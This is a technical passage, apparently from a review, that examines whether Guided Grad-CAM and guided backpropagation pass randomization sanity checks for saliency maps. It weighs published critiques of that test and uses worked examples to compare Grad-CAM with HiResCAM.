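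Selvaraju and colleagues had seen a hint of this when they tried guided gradients inside Grad-CAM. The heatmaps became less class-specific but slightly better at localisation, so the discarded negative gradients evidently carried some class information. In discussing another variant, which used absolute gradients, they pointed out that most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the localisation score doesn't fully measure whether a heatmap can separate two. A method can therefore lose class information and still draw a good box around the only animal in the picture.

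### Why the Grad-CAM factor doesn't rescue the product

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM heatmap, which changes when the weights do. A product can change when only one of its factors does, so the presence of guided backpropagation doesn't fully explain the failure. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) relies on that explanation when it extends its criticism of guided backpropagation to Guided Grad-CAM. The result depends on how much each factor varies from pixel to pixel.

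Consider four pixels. Suppose that randomizing the upper layers leaves the guided values alone and completely reverses the order of the Grad-CAM values:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM, trained weights | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Product, trained weights | 0.810 | 0.016 | 0.250 | 0.004 |
| Grad-CAM, random weights | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
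| Product, random weights | 0.360 | 0.010 | 0.300 | 0.009 |

The rank correlation between the two Grad-CAM rows is −1, the lowest possible value. Between the two products it is 1, because the pixels are in the order 1, 3, 2, 4 in both. The guided value of pixel 1 is 90 times that of pixel 4, so pixel 4 would rank above pixel 1 only if its heatmap value were more than 90 times as large, and here it is only 2.25 times as large.

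Pixels with similar guided values swap order more easily. Pixels 2 and 4 nearly swap here, at 0.010 and 0.009. But in a real image, neighbouring pixels get almost the same Grad-CAM value, so wherever the heatmap isn't zero, their order depends almost entirely on guided backpropagation.

Adebayo and colleagues found something similar in methods that multiply the gradient by the image. When they replaced the gradient with random numbers, the image's structure still dominated the product, especially for images like MNIST digits, where most pixels are zero.

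The exception is a heatmap value of exactly zero. If the random weights had given pixel 1 a Grad-CAM value of 0, its product would also have been 0, and the brightest pixel would have turned black. Grad-CAM's final ReLU produces zeros wherever the weighted sum of feature maps is negative, and random α's are negative about half the time, so whole regions could appear or vanish. Guided Grad-CAM therefore need not fail the test on every image. But in the 2018 experiments, its maps hardly changed when only the upper layers were random, and the bug in the early layers does not explain that result.

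## Do the criticisms of the randomization test rescue Guided Grad-CAM?

The criticisms mostly don't rescue Guided Grad-CAM. The critics give good reasons not to rank methods by this test, and they show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. But they experimented only on guided backpropagation, not on Guided Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation also draws nearly the same map for two different classes, a simpler objection that requires no random weights and that their arguments don't answer.

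### Pictures with only one object

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the failures to the choice of test images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, and the two maps would then look alike even if the method were perfect. ImageNet photographs have a milder version of the problem, since they often show one centred object. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test it on.

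Their remedy is to add tasks in which the trained network should ignore part of the picture. In one, they put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and the other from a group that included baboon. The label was always the class from the espresso group. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs until it was right about 77% of the time. With both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, the fine-tuned network's maps highlighted only the espresso. Maps from a random ResNet-18, and from a pretrained one without the fine-tuning, highlighted both halves. Guided backpropagation therefore passed, and it also passed on ordinary digits when the network was trained to tell whole digits from ones with the bottom half missing.

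The evidence consists of example maps, without similarity scores. It also fits the earlier explanation of the failure, that guided maps leave out whatever the trained convolutional layers filter out. Fine-tuning can make those layers stop responding to baboons, since "baboon" is never the right answer. The experiment doesn't show whether a guided map would move from the espresso to the baboon in a network that recognises both. In the photograph of the dog and cat, the guided map did not move. Yona and Greenfeld don't endorse guided backpropagation either, but conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish it from the plain gradient.

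The result also depends on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, randomized three object-detection networks and scored the resulting maps out of 7 on visual criteria. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. The 7 isn't evidence for the method, because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to modify and behaves like the plain gradient. Integrated gradients, which averages true gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, scored 5 on Faster R-CNN.

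### Why noise scores well

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the scoring. Let A and B be patches from the same position in two maps, one from the trained network and one from the randomized network. Their SSIM is

```
 2·μA·μB + C1         2·σAB + C2
----------------  ×  ----------------
μA² + μB² + C1       σA² + σB² + C2
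```

μ is a patch's average and σ² is its variance. The covariance σAB is positive when the two patches tend to be bright in the same places. C1 and C2 are small constants.

Suppose both patches have the same average, so that the first fraction is 1, and both have a variance of 0.05. Let C2 be 0.0009, a common value for maps scaled from 0 to 1. If the patches share most of their pattern, with a covariance of 0.04, the SSIM is 0.80. If they are unrelated noise, the covariance is about 0 and the SSIM is about 0.01. Because a low score counts as passing, a method that ignored the network and output new random pixels each time would do almost as well as possible.

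Binder and colleagues prove that if the patch averages are fixed and covariance can't be negative, expected SSIM is lowest when covariance is zero. They prove equivalent results for Spearman rank correlation and squared error, so changing the measure doesn't solve the problem. Plain gradients in deep ReLU networks are statistically similar to noise, which may partly explain their good results on the test.

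This argument weakens the case for the plain gradient, but it doesn't help guided backpropagation. Noise makes two maps differ, so it can't explain why a map stays the same.

### What a faithful map should keep

Another of their arguments is a partial defence of guided backpropagation. The network computes g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and g is the upper layers, which the test randomizes. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, g(φ(x)) can't respond to it either, whatever g is. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel a value near zero both before and after randomization.

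Binder and colleagues illustrated this by randomizing VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and computing maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn, back to the pixels. Skin, grass and the surface of a lake were unimportant in the maps both before and after randomization.

Dropping the signs from the maps before comparing them can greatly raise their rank correlation. Suppose the lower layers set 60 of 100 pixels to zero, and randomizing the upper layers puts the other 40 in an unrelated order. The maps from before and after randomization then share only the positions of the zeros. If the researcher drops the signs, those 60 pixels tie for last place in both maps, and the correlation averages about 0.92. With the signs kept, and the other values equally often positive and negative, the 60 pixels tie for the middle and the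 correlation averages about 0. A high correlation between unsigned maps is therefore weak evidence that a method has failed.

Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34, the class scores still correlated strongly with the originals. If randomizing a layer changes the network only a little, a faithful map should also change only a little.

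They also argue that strong activations tend to keep dominating under random weights. For example, a unit might have two equally large groups of inputs, one at least ten times as strong as the other. By their formula, if the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding it. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, dispute that this explains the unchanged maps. They sent signals back through VGG-16 from only the strongest 10% of a layer's activations, and then from only the weakest 10% of its nonzero activations. From the higher layers, both gave nearly the same result, so the maps don't seem to depend on the strong activations.

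These criticisms don't excuse guided backpropagation's failure on the last layer. When Sixt and colleagues randomized VGG-16's last layer, which sets how much each feature counts towards each class, the maps stayed identical. The ignored pixels should have stayed dark, but the values of the remaining pixels should have changed. Binder and colleagues agree that changing the parameters should change the explanation, but they would use the test only to check whether it does, not to rank the methods that pass.

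### Guided backpropagation's good occlusion result

Binder and colleagues began with a conflict between the randomization test and a test that blurs parts of the image. They used each method's map to choose the 30 most important regions of an image, replaced them one by one with blurred copies, and measured how far the network's prediction fell, averaging the results over 1,000 ImageNet images. Guided backpropagation does badly under randomization, but on this test it clearly beat the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients.

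This is the best evidence in guided backpropagation's favour because it concerns the trained network that people use, but it doesn't show that the map explains the choice of class. Blurring destroys edges and texture, which are what guided maps highlight. If a photograph has one main object, a map of that object's outline can also find the important regions without depending on the class. An edge detector would have been a useful control, but Binder and colleagues did not include one. They acknowledge that the altered images are partly implausible and that altering them differently would give different results.

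The plain gradient is also fairly easy to beat. In the original comparison, guided backpropagation agreed with occlusion less well than Grad-CAM did.

### Attempts to repair the test

Binder and colleagues suggest measuring changes only in the pixels that the network's intact layers respond to, and excluding whatever passes through skip connections. They admit that such refinements are hard to define formally or must be tailored to each architecture. Hedström and co-authors proposed another fix in 2023. According to Zheng and colleagues, it uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise.

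Researchers can also randomize the layers starting from the input. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists this bottom-up order alongside the usual top-down one. Binder and colleagues think it could be more informative, because it removes the strongly activated features that the top-down order preserves. Guided backpropagation would probably do better on this version of the test, because its maps do change when the early layers are random. But the doubt is whether its maps depend on the upper layers, and passing would do little to resolve that.

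Recent papers still run the test, with adjustments. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. It reports the rank correlation of unsigned maps and a comparison of local edge directions. But the proof about noise also applies to rank correlation, and removing the signs can inflate the score.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) keeps SSIM and treats the test as a complementary check. It compares maps from SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, before and after randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16. The maps barely change by rank correlation (about 1.00) or edge-direction score (about 0.99), but their SSIM is only 0.45–0.56. A "pass" or "fail" therefore means little unless we know which measure was used, how signs were treated and which layers were randomized.

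### Reading the map as input information

Zheng and colleagues defend guided backpropagation by reinterpreting its maps. In their account, a map shows the input information that the network used in its decision, not how important each pixel was, so its insensitivity to randomizing the upper layers' weights is expected.

They extend the 2018 explanation, in which random filters redraw the image, to other methods that drop negative signals. Their proof requires random weights that favour no direction, but they needn't be normally distributed. When they set nearly all the weights in VGG-16's upper layers to zero instead of randomizing them, the guided maps lost much of their content. The maps therefore depend on the upper layers sending back a broad mixture of signals, but it hardly matters whether training produced that mixture.

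In a more practical experiment, they fed guided maps back into a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For some images, the network made the same decision from the map alone, and it was less prone to error on those images. So the maps contain information the network can use.

The phrase "used in the decision" still seems too strong. By their own theorem, a small random network with enough filters returns approximately the whole input, even though it hasn't learned to make any decision. It would be safer to say that a guided map shows which parts of the picture pass through the network's filters.

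Newer research has not vindicated Guided Grad-CAM. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give guided backpropagation as their example of a sanity-check failure. They trace the failure to its modified backward rule and mark Grad-CAM as a partial pass. Their tables of test results have no row for Guided Grad-CAM.

### What this means for the product

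The gap in those tables is typical. Yona and Greenfeld, Binder and colleagues, Padmanabhan and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues did not test Guided Grad-CAM, so any defense of it has to be inferred from results for one of its two components. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) do discuss it in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. They found that such tests give different results for text and images, but they still say that Guided Grad-CAM does not pass, and cite Sixt and colleagues for the reason.

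Guided backpropagation's insensitivity to the class is separate evidence against it. The dog-and-cat comparison uses one trained network and one photograph and changes only the class, so objections about noise, skip connections or the choice of similarity measure don't apply.

The Grad-CAM factor partly addresses this objection because it restores class sensitivity at the level of regions, but it can't do so for the detail inside a region. If a user asks about two breeds for the same dog, and the heatmap covers the dog both times, the two Guided Grad-CAM maps will show almost the same fur and ears. The user might take the ears as the reason for one breed, even though they appear in both maps.

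### Passing does not make Grad-CAM faithful

A heatmap can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong place, so passing the test is not enough reason to discard the guided half and trust the heatmap alone.

Grad-CAM can do this because of the averaging step that Draelos and Carin criticised. Take a network with one feature map of two locations and a single fully connected layer after it. Let the score be 6 times the first value plus 0 times the second:

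| | Location 1 | Location 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 3 | 4 |
| Gradient of the score | 6 | 0 |
| Contribution to the score | 18 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM (average gradient 3) | 9 | 12 |
| HiResCAM | 18 | 0 |

Grad-CAM makes the second location the brighter of the two, even though it contributed nothing. HiResCAM skips the averaging and shows the contributions correctly. If the guided map were equally strong at both locations, Guided Grad-CAM would repeat Grad-CAM's mistake, because the product would also be brighter at the second location. In a network with many feature maps, random weights would change the averages and therefore the heatmap, so Grad-CAM could pass the randomization test and still have this fault.

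HiResCAM's guarantee requires a single fully connected layer after the last convolutional layer. If the network also averages each feature map before that layer, as ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets do, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce the same heatmap. Every location in a feature map then has the same gradient, so Grad-CAM loses no information by averaging the gradients.

To measure the difference, Draelos and Carin built versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 with one fully connected layer and no averaging step. Grad-CAM deviated from the true contributions for all 20 object classes they tested. They also showed crowd workers 250 pairs of heatmaps from the ResNet-34 version. For most classes, the workers more often chose Grad-CAM's map as the one focused on the object. For dogs, they chose Grad-CAM in 53% of answers and HiResCAM in 26%, although only HiResCAM correctly showed which locations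 had raised the score.
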